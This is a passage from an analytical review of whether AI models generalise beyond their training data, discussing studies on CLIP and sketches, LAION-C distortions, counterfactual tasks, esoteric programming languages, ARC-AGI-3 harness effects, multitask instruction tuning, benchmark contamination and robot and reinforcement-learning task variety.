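| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Quick doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% |

The sketch results closely match those of the Tübingen group. CLIP trained almost only on photographs reached 44% of the accuracy it had when its training data included sketches of the tested objects. As Kempf and colleagues added such sketches, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to their number, as one would expect if accuracy had been low because the training data lacked them.

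In the middle column, training on clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles raised accuracy on sketches by nearly 11 points, even though DomainNet's sketches were held out. Clip art and paintings helped most. Broad data can therefore help with a style that is missing from training, at least when related styles are present. The LAION experiment couldn't show this because the Tübingen researchers removed all renditions together. Whether clip art "covers" sketches depends on how widely one defines resemblance.

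Training on the other styles in DomainNet doesn't reliably help, however. It did nothing for accuracy on paintings and very little for accuracy on doodles. Including doodles of the tested objects raised accuracy on doodles from under 5% to over 50%, so the model could learn to recognise them, but it needed examples in that style as well as photographs and other kinds of drawing.

Kempf and colleagues repeated the sketch and clip-art experiments with two other image networks, two larger base datasets and a different contrastive objective. Training on more styles usually helped, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to one network. The gains were smaller with the larger datasets. On CC12M, for example, accuracy on sketches rose only from 48.3% to 51.2%, probably in part because CC12M already contains many sketches. The base datasets had about half a million to 10 million images, even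 fewer than in the experiments with LAION-Natural. Kempf and colleagues suggested repeating the experiments on LAION-Natural but lacked the computing power to do so.

They also suggest that much of the accuracy CLIP kept after the 2023 pruning may come from combining familiar objects with familiar styles.

Retraining CLIP takes a lot of compute, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, instead tried to make an already trained CLIP model forget DomainNet images. They trained it further to make these images indistinguishable from random noise in its internal features, while also training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its doodles from 12.1% to 0.3%.

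Making CLIP forget sketches gives much weaker evidence than retraining it without them. Accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch hardly changed, from 32.3% to 30.7%. If the model had forgotten sketches as a domain, accuracy should have fallen on both sketch tests. It seems to have become worse at DomainNet in particular. The procedure also damages features directly, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show what the model would have learned if sketches had been missing from the start. Son and colleagues present it only as an approximation, because retraining CLIP without particular domains takes too much compute.

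Language models have a similar problem with contamination, but copies can be harder to spot in text because two maths problems, for example, can have the same content and share almost no wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such pairs semantic duplicates and point out that standard methods for removing test questions from training data miss them. They searched the data used in the later training of Olmo 3, an open language model, for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions, and fine-tuned models on duplicates to measure the effect.

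The fine-tuned models improved on held-out questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. At realistic contamination rates, semantic duplicates could raise scores on the held-out questions about as much as exact copies did, or more. Deleting copies of individual test questions may therefore leave much of the benefit in place, as it did with sketches. The experiment added data during fine-tuning rather than removing it from pretraining, so it can't show how much of a language model's general ability depends on coverage.

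Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned on questions that weren't semantic duplicates but had similar embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. This produced no such gain. At least for text, then, a similarity score like the one in the 2023 CLIP study can group training examples that help with a test together with examples that don't.

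## Tests designed to fall outside the pretraining data

Outsiders can't retrain most leading models or search their training data, but they can build test inputs or tasks that the pretraining data is unlikely to contain. If a model succeeds only because its pretraining data covered similar cases, it should fail on these tests.

Results from these tests can mislead. A model may succeed because its pretraining data contained something similar that nobody found, or fail because the new task is harder than the familiar one. A convincing test has to be unfamiliar without being harder, and both conditions are difficult to show.

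### New ways to distort a photograph

ImageNet-C used to be the usual test of how well models handle corrupted images. It adds defects such as blur, noise and compression marks to ImageNet photographs. These defects were new to models trained on clean ImageNet pictures. But in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar pictures in the web dataset LAION-400M by searching for the names of the corruptions. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle an unfamiliar corruption.

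They replaced the old corruptions with six artificial ones, each at five strengths, and applied them to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair. Random guessing would score about 6%. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which handle both text and images.

Nineteen people also took the test in a darkened laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The practice rounds used other distortions, so nobody could get used to the ones in the test beforehand. The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. For the models, it shows the best score among those that Li and colleagues list individually.

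| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Sections slide sideways and the colours separate | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured lines replace the whole picture | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares in a grid become lighter or darker | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
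| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover most of the object | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover most of the object | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model, a version of EVA, averaged 67.5%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, and even that figure combines different people, because each participant saw only two of the distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. That is fair overall, but nearly all of the lead comes from the last three distortions, and the best person was ahead on mosaics.

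Three large models with CLIP pretraining on web images averaged 55% to 58% accuracy on the distorted images, while the listed networks trained only on ImageNet averaged 19% to 33%. If the pretraining data didn't contain these distortions, the larger models learned something that works beyond that data. Their higher accuracy then wouldn't fit a strict coverage explanation, in which broad data helps only with distortions it contains.

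It's less clear that they learned it from broad data, since they were also much bigger networks. A smaller CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion images, averaged 36.4%. A model of similar size pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, averaged 47.1%. The ImageNet-21k model divides pictures into finer pieces, which may account for some of the difference, but broader data wasn't enough to put CLIP ahead.

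### Fine-tuning, masking and backgrounds

Developers had fine-tuned all of these CLIP and EVA models on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This would have taught them the categories and the look of undistorted pictures, but not the distortions. LAION-C therefore gives the models a familiar task with familiar subjects, and only the distortions are new.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large CLIP model on about 336,000 distorted training images, to check that the distorted images still contained enough information for a model to classify them. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The gains would probably have been much smaller if pretraining had already included many similar images, so such images probably don't explain the model's original scores.

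Some of the models, though, had been trained on a task similar to one of the distortions, stickers that cover parts of the picture. EVA and another model, BEiTv2, learn partly by masked image modelling, in which the developer hides parts of each picture and trains the network to fill them in. The larger EVA model scored 53.4% on stickers and the large BEiTv2 scored 43.8%, while the CLIP models scored between 19% and 25%. Li and colleagues suggest masking as a possible reason the models did better than people on covered objects.

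Masking can't be the full explanation, because the same BEiTv2 model scored only 11.8% when geometric shapes covered the object. The paper gives conflicting figures for one CLIP model on these two distortions, so comparing models on them requires some caution.

Models may also be using the background. Stickers and shapes cover 62% to 93% of the object, but the rest of the picture is still an ordinary photograph. A model trained on many pictures of boats on water might recognise a boat from the water around it. Li and colleagues think models do use such cues. They also found that models and people tended to make mistakes on different pictures.

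This makes the models' biggest leads over people weak evidence of extrapolation. Even in the luminance checkerboard, each square is a piece of a photograph that is too light or too dark, and such photographs are common on the web. The glitched and vertical-line pictures are better evidence because their distortions disrupt the entire image. The best models only roughly matched the best people on those, but 58% and 78% are still far above chance with 16 categories to choose from.

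### How to tell whether a distortion is new

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. The search of LAION-400M showed that ImageNet-C's corruptions were common, but they report no matching search for LAION-C's. Photomosaics and glitch art are popular online, and the researchers based their glitch effect on a public program.

The researchers also point out that models do worse on LAION-C, but this doesn't show that its images are new to the models, because the test was designed to be difficult. The researchers chose the distortions partly for their difficulty, and set the highest strength so that either people or a standard vision model would perform at chance.

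The remaining check uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. Li and colleagues used features from a CLIP model and measured a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. So LAION-C as a whole looks less like LAION than ImageNet-C does.

However, the distance describes whole collections, so a million mosaics among 400 million web images would hardly change it. Even a small share can affect test results, as renditions in the pretraining data did for CLIP. The two best models on LAION-C also did most of their pretraining on other collections, of 30 and 38 million images, so a distance from LAION doesn't directly show what was new to them.

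A thorough check would search the pretraining set for images resembling each distortion, with resemblance defined in advance. This is possible for models trained on LAION, but not for closed models such as GPT-4o. Even a test that passes may not stay new, because later training sets can include it. Developers can also tailor training to a test without including its images. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, citing earlier work which found that some methods for improving robustness did well on ImageNet-C only because they trained on similar corruptions.

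### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Researchers can test a language model by changing one rule of a task it does well. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks, which they called counterfactual tasks once altered, and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well on both versions if they are equally hard.

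One task was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9, for example, 5 + 6 is written 12, meaning one nine plus two. Each model answered 1,000 questions per base. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with and without an instruction to think step by step, and with that instruction plus 16 worked examples. The last column shows results from a comprehension check, in which the model only had to give the next number in that base.

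| Base | Answer directly | Step by step | Step by step, 16 examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 could usually give the next number in base 9 but got most base-9 sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but much rarer. How common a base is seems to matter more than how close it is to 10, as the coverage explanation predicts.

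GPT-4 must have learned a procedure for base-10 addition that worked on new numbers, rather than simply memorising sums. It scored 83.4% on four-digit addition, and there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so it is unlikely to have trained on most of the answers. But the procedure didn't work well in other bases, and accuracy on four-digit sums in base 9 was only 14.6%.

Sixteen worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9. GPT-4 probably already had most of the ability it needed, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it to add from scratch. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap with base 10 remained, and they conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

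Another task was to work out the output of short computer programs. Python counts the items in a list from 0, so item 1 is the second item. Wu and colleagues told the models to use "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it counts from 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%, though it answered 90.9% of much simpler questions about ThonPy correctly.

Established languages such as MATLAB and R also count from 1, so only the combination of this convention with Python was unusual. In the CLIP experiments described earlier, models could often combine familiar objects in unfamiliar ways, but GPT-4 struggled to combine two familiar programming conventions.

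LAION-C changes how a picture looks without changing the right answer, whereas ThonPy changes the right answer for the same program. GPT-4's training on Python therefore led it towards answers that were now wrong. Ben-David and colleagues' joint error describes this case, in which similar inputs don't help if the right answers differ. A low score on ThonPy may reflect a failure to override what the model learned from Python rather than an inability to handle something new.

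Wu and colleagues write that nobody can be certain how rare the altered tasks' conditions are in pretraining data, and they don't claim that the tasks were absent from it. They also admit that it is hard to make the altered tasks as difficult as the originals, because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol.

### Later models on changed rules

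GPT-4 is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published results for these tasks on the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) still found a large gap in smaller models. Models with 7 and 3 billion parameters, trained by rewarding correct answers, scored 74.8% and 64.2% on ordinary questions but 41.2% and 36.0% on questions with contrary-to-fact rules. In their written reasoning, the models tended to rely on remembered facts instead of the new rule.

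Arithmetic in unusual bases also remains a problem for some reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight openly available models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem, with numbers of one to ten digits. Every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once. Base 7 multiplication was the hardest of the four combinations of base and operation they tested. On average, a model failed all 32 attempts at 40% of those problems.

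The models often failed a problem on the first attempt but solved it on a later one. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model got 8% right on its first attempt but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, so it could evidently do the task, though very unreliably. The same model never succeeded on base 7 multiplication with seven or more digits. The models may be converting to base 10 and back, which adds steps and chances for error, so some of the difficulty could come from the longer calculation rather than from a lack of base 7 examples in training.

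Reasoning also seems to help with altered images. *Reasoning or Reciting?* included chess with the knights and bishops swapped. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count the pieces in pictures of altered chess starting positions. The three reasoning models each scored above 26%, while the two models without built-in reasoning scored below 10%. None of them did well, but these models are generally weak at counting objects in pictures.

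Frontier models still have trouble with another kind of "what if" question. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six of them on tracing the consequences of imagined changes to the world, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62. These open-ended questions don't test whether a model can still carry out a familiar procedure when a rule changes, so the result doesn't measure progress since 2023.

### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

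A different approach keeps the problem and changes the programming language. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models to solve them in esoteric languages, which people invent mostly for amusement. Brainfuck programs use only eight symbols, Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays.

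The prompt included the full documentation for each language the models were tested on. The best of them solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript but no more than nine in any esoteric language. The table gives the highest score by any model with any method, including methods that let the model correct its program after errors.

| Language | GitHub repositories with its tag | Best score |
|---|---|---|
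| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse to leaving the pretraining distribution. They can't search the training data of closed models, so they estimate how common each language is in it from the number of public code repositories. They add that developers have no commercial reason to train on such languages later. Unlike ThonPy, these languages may appear in the training data, but they are very unlikely to make up more than a tiny share of it.

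But the languages are also difficult by design. Among these five, scores don't fall as the languages get rarer, as they should if rarity were the main cause of failure. Models did best on Befunge-98, which has fewer than a twentieth as many repositories as Brainfuck. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any problems in it. Models solved so few problems overall that the order could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that how a language works matters at least as much as how rare it is.

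Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with earlier work on Pyth, a rare language derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help more when they relate to something the model has already learned. That fits the looser meaning of coverage, which requires the components of a task to be familiar but not the task itself. A fairer test of rarity would use a new language that is as easy as Python but has different words and symbols, and would give the same problems to human programmers who didn't know the language.

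### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, handles the problem of difficulty much better because its creators tested it on people. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. About 500 members of the public played the games before release, and people could solve all of them. The benchmark also measures how many actions a player needs, so trying every possible move doesn't earn a high score.

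When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's revised figures. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model saves.

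Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that changes to the harness greatly improved Sol's results.

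The same model, Astra, scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, so pretraining can't explain the gap. Losing track of its earlier reasoning lowered Astra's score. The low scores in March may therefore have been partly due to poor memory between moves, rather than an inability to learn unfamiliar rules.

ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of general intelligence. The 62.7% score comes from games in the benchmark's semi-private set, so copying solutions from the public games wouldn't be enough. Astra's notes show it working out each game's mechanics and recording them in a compact shorthand of its own. With the second harness, it also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. One would expect this from a model that can learn new rules quickly.

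Another explanation is that Astra trained on similar environments. Some ARC-AGI-3 games are public, and a developer could make many more in the same style. ARC Prize itself describes the benchmark as tightly bounded in scope and format, with fixed rules and definite goals. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, a familiar idea in video games. Practice on thousands of such games could teach a model how to explore this kind of environment, even if every game in the test were new to it.

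No public evidence settles the matter. ARC Prize's account doesn't cover what Astra trained on, and outsiders can't check. The account gives good evidence that Astra learns each game's rules during play, but a model could have acquired that skill by training on similar games. Keeping the test games private guards against training on the games themselves (sample contamination), but not against training on similar ones (domain contamination). A better test would be a new set of games with a different format and different kinds of goal, given to Astra before OpenAI could train on anything like them.

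Even if Astra does generalise better, broad pretraining may not be the reason. Frontier developers also train their models extensively after pretraining, often by rewarding success on tasks, and a finished model's score doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

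## Multitask training on real language and robot tasks

For language models, the idea behind Cong and Zhao's task comprehensiveness goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word on web pages, but doing that well requires many skills. Predicting the word after "the French for bread is" requires some translation, predicting what follows "12 + 7 =" requires arithmetic, and predicting the last line of an article may require summarising it. Learning tasks this way, without anyone picking them out or labelling them, is called *implicit multitask learning*.

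Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a document. GPT-2 did not use the test's 127,000 training examples.

In *explicit multitask learning*, developers collect labelled datasets for many tasks and train one model on all of them. The line between this and pretraining on web text is blurry. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is the same data someone would collect to train a quiz model. They suspect that such material explains much of what language models can do zero-shot. If so, the models succeed through coverage, because the web contains worked examples of the task.

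Sanh and colleagues didn't test this by removing the lists. But in explicit training, researchers know which tasks they added, so they can run a related experiment in which they leave out one kind of task and see whether training on the others helps with it.

### Leaving out a whole kind of task

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, fine-tuned a pretrained 137-billion-parameter model on the templated data, and called the resulting model FLAN. To test it on natural language inference, they fine-tuned a version without any inference datasets, and they did the same for each other cluster they tested.

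FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets when using whichever instruction wording did best on separate development data. On most datasets, it also did better than the same model before fine-tuning, which is the more useful comparison.

Sanh and colleagues trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, on a mix of tasks that left out four at once: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets for these tasks, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. It beat GPT-3 on every inference dataset. The same model without multitask training did not, so training on other tasks had clearly helped.

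It is harder to say how new the omitted tasks were. When Wei and colleagues tested inference, they also left the paraphrase cluster out of training, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one follows from the other. But their rule still let them train on reading comprehension, including BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about passages. Deciding whether a passage supports a "yes" is also similar to inference.

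Sanh and colleagues admit that task categories are "fuzzy". They grouped datasets mainly by format, because many of them require skills such as common sense. A model tested on a category left out of training may therefore face a new format while using skills it has already practised.

Leaving a task out of fine-tuning doesn't remove it from pretraining. Sanh and colleagues checked that data for the omitted tasks hadn't leaked into the pretraining text, but ordinary web text contains many examples of people arguing that one thing follows from another. Fine-tuning may have mostly taught the models to recognise requests for things they could already do.

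Several results fit this reading. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on the same datasets without natural-language instructions, the model did much worse on tasks left out of fine-tuning. Instructions also helped little on tests that took the form of finishing a sentence or paragraph, which the model had already practised a lot in pretraining. FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven common-sense and pronoun tasks, most of which had this form. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from HellaSwag, the test of everyday continuations, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%.

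### Hundreds of tasks

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. They fine-tuned T5, the model behind T0, on 757 of the English tasks to produce Tk-Instruct. They tested it on 119 English tasks from other categories, and removed any training task that shared a dataset with a test task. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order.

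| Method | Parameters | Score on 119 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer from a worked example | None | 28.5 |
| T5 without multitask training | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Tk-Instruct scored almost ten points higher than InstructGPT, but 12 points lower than a model trained on the test tasks themselves. Training on other tasks therefore helped, but not as much as training on the test tasks.

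T0 scored surprisingly low, barely above the same kind of model without multitask training. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions differed too much from the ones T0 was trained on. Their own experiments with a smaller model support this. A model trained on written task definitions scored 45.0 when the test prompt gave only a definition, while one trained on two worked examples per task, without definitions, scored 22.4 on the same prompts. So a model trained on hundreds of tasks can still fail on a new one because the prompt format is unfamiliar. Training on both definitions and examples made the model much less sensitive to how the task was presented.

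Wang and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by a roughly constant amount, so each further gain took many more tasks than the last. Adding examples of each task stopped helping after 64, which fits the bounds described earlier, in which more examples per task can't always make up for too few tasks. A smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored about the same as a larger one trained on 128 tasks (48.0 versus 48.4).

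FLAN improved similarly as Wei and colleagues added task clusters, with no sign of levelling off at seven clusters, though the sentiment analysis cluster added very little. Each new cluster also added datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of task variety from the effect of the number of tasks.

These curves are consistent with either coverage or extrapolation. Wang and colleagues chose the tasks at random, so a larger set was also more likely to contain a task similar to a test task.

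### When tasks interfere

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN at five sizes. Multitask training made the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at tasks left out of the training, and improved only those with 68 and 137 billion. One explanation they offer is that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity, while the larger ones had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

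But size can't be the whole explanation, because T0's method helped a model with only 3 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues suggest that it may have helped because their model had learned to fill gaps in text before learning to continue it, or because their prompts were more varied than FLAN's. They left the question of which mattered for later work.

Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured interference more directly in *ExT5*. They fine-tuned T5 on every pair of eight task families, such as summarisation and dialogue, and compared the results on each family with those from training on that family alone. This gave 56 comparisons, two for each of the 28 pairs. Training on a pair was worse in 21 of them when the amount of data from the tested family was the same, and in 38 when total compute was the same.

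The effects of training on tasks together varied a lot. Adding summarisation to the training cut the score on quiz questions from 14.7 to 7.8, with the same amount of quiz data. Scores for turning questions into formal database queries improved whichever other task family was added.

These results were a poor guide to choosing pretraining tasks. Aribandi and colleagues mixed labelled tasks into T5's pretraining on web text, then fine-tuned each model on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Without any labelled tasks, the model scored 76.1. Adding 48 tasks from the families that had helped others most raised the score to 76.4, while adding random sets of 55 tasks raised it to 77.0 on average. Using all 107 tasks raised it to 79.9. They conclude that adding many varied tasks generally works better than trying to choose the best ones.

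However, the 107 tasks included the SuperGLUE tasks themselves. A larger random selection would probably contain more of them, so part of the improvement could come from additional training on the test tasks.

Results on tasks outside the mixture are more informative. The standard-sized model's score on science questions rose from 26.5 to 36.4. Its English-to-German translation score rose from 28.30 to 28.32, and its accuracy at picking out names in text rose from 85.8% to 86.5%. The mixture contained many question-answering datasets but nothing similar to translation or picking out names. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the largest gain came on the task that most resembled the training tasks, as the coverage explanation predicts. The other gains suggest at most a little extrapolation.

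A model trained on the 107 labelled tasks without web text did far worse than the models trained on both. The benefit of adding the tasks shrank as the models grew, from 3.8 points on SuperGLUE at the standard size to 0.4 at the largest. The larger models may have already learned from web text most of what they could learn from the tasks, although the largest also had less room to improve, since it scored 90.2 without them.

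### Practising for the test

If practice on similar tasks helps this much, a high benchmark score may partly reflect how much practice the developers gave the model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. Developers can do it without putting any test questions in the training data, for example by adding other multiple-choice questions to pretraining or choosing the pretraining data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers don't consider this cheating, but it makes models hard to compare.

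They tested 56 models that had only been pretrained, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 did much better than older ones on MMLU's exam questions and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K.

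| Test | Newer models' lead | Difference after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Equal practice removed 93% of the difference on MMLU and 97% on GSM8K. Older models gained the most, and some went from chance to well above it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues couldn't inspect the newer models' training data, so they inferred the cause of the gap from the effect of practice. Heavy practice could also hide a real advantage that the newer models had for some other reason. But the researchers produced a similar gap themselves by giving the practice data to older models, which then outscored the unmodified versions by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

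The researchers also changed the format of the questions. In a *cloze* test, the model never sees a list of options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead on HellaSwag or on ARC, a set of school science questions. When the same questions were multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to cloze reduced the lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

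Familiarity with the format may likewise explain some of the advantage that educational web pages gave on MMLU in the earlier retraining experiments.

Even after the adjustment, scores rose with pretraining compute, which accounted for nearly all the remaining variation. Pretraining evidently supplied something that the practice data didn't. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and later models have had far more training after pretraining, which makes it even harder to prepare models equally.

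Developers have become more careful about overlap between training data and tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 tasks in a training set with 3,251 benchmark items, checking for exact matches, near duplicates and similar meaning. This can find reused or closely paraphrased problems, but it isn't designed to exclude training tasks that practise the same skill on different material. Such tasks produced the gaps on MMLU and GSM8K.

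### Household robots

Task variety is easier to see in robot training because researchers can list every task they include. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator with 365 kitchen tasks. Some use a single skill, such as opening a drawer or turning a knob, while others, such as making coffee, combine several.

For 300 of the tasks, people controlled the simulated robot to record 100 demonstrations per task. The researchers pretrained a robot model, GR00T N1.5, on demonstrations of either 50 or all 300 of these tasks. They then fine-tuned it on target tasks and tested it in kitchens that weren't in the pretraining data. The table gives success rates on the 16 target tasks that combined several skills and were absent from pretraining.

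| Pretraining data | 50 demonstrations per new task | 500 demonstrations per new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 33.3% |
| 50 tasks | 23.8% | 38.5% |
| 300 tasks | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| 300 tasks plus generated demonstrations | 22.7% | 42.1% |

When there was little data for the new tasks, pretraining on 300 tasks instead of 50 raised success by 8.5 points. The same change added only 2.5 points on combined tasks that were in both pretraining sets. The larger set therefore helped more with unfamiliar tasks, but it also contained six times as many demonstrations, so some of the gain could come from the amount of data rather than its variety. A comparison with 600 demonstrations of each of the 50 tasks would separate the two effects.

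Most of the benefit seems to be faster learning of new tasks, because the robot could hardly do them without further training. In a different test, the researchers trained GR00T on the 300 human-demonstrated tasks and tested it in the pretraining kitchens. It succeeded 43.0% of the time on single-skill tasks, 9.6% on combined tasks from its training data and 4.4% on new combined tasks. The new tasks used the same basic skills, so they were largely inside the training data by the looser definition of coverage, but practising those skills wasn't enough for GR00T to combine them reliably.

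Adding generated demonstrations didn't help. A program called MimicGen used the human demonstrations to generate up to 10,000 more for each of 60 single-skill tasks. This produced about 1,600 hours of data, compared with roughly 400 hours from people. With 50 demonstrations per new task, adding the generated data lowered the success rate from 32.3% to 22.7%, slightly below the result with only 50 human-demonstrated tasks.

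Nasiriany and colleagues attribute this to the uneven quality of the generated demonstrations. The generated data may also have shifted training away from combining skills, because MimicGen produced only single-skill tasks. Success on single-skill tasks hardly changed, at 57.0% without the generated data and 56.9% with it.

Learning tasks one after another caused much worse interference. In another experiment, the robot first learned 65 single-skill tasks and succeeded in 41.5% of attempts. After it trained on 20 combined tasks, its success rate on the original 65 fell to 13.9%. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new tasks overwrites what a model learned before, so a model can lose the ability to do a task it was trained on.

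### Reinforcement learning in many environments

Since 2025, much of the work on task variety has used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. An *environment* supplies the problems and checks the answers. The models are already pretrained, so these experiments measure what additional variety contributes after pretraining.

The most direct test is in *RLVE* (2025). *RLVE* trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better on those 50 when they had trained on more environments. The rest of the setup stayed the same, so this is better evidence for the effect of variety than the robot comparison.

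But all the test environments, like the training ones, posed problems with answers that a program could check. A model trained on 256 environments is also more likely than one trained on fewer to have practised something close to each test. To tell whether the gain comes from such practice or from learning a general method, researchers could measure how similar each test environment is to its closest training environment and see whether the gain remains where the similarity is low.

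*EnvFactory* (2026) applies the same idea to models that use software tools. Increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 and then to 85 improved three sizes of the Qwen3 language model on unfamiliar tool-use tasks. The first increase helped more, which the researchers interpret as diminishing returns, perhaps because later environments overlapped with earlier ones. However, the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second should produce a smaller gain even if every environment were equally useful.

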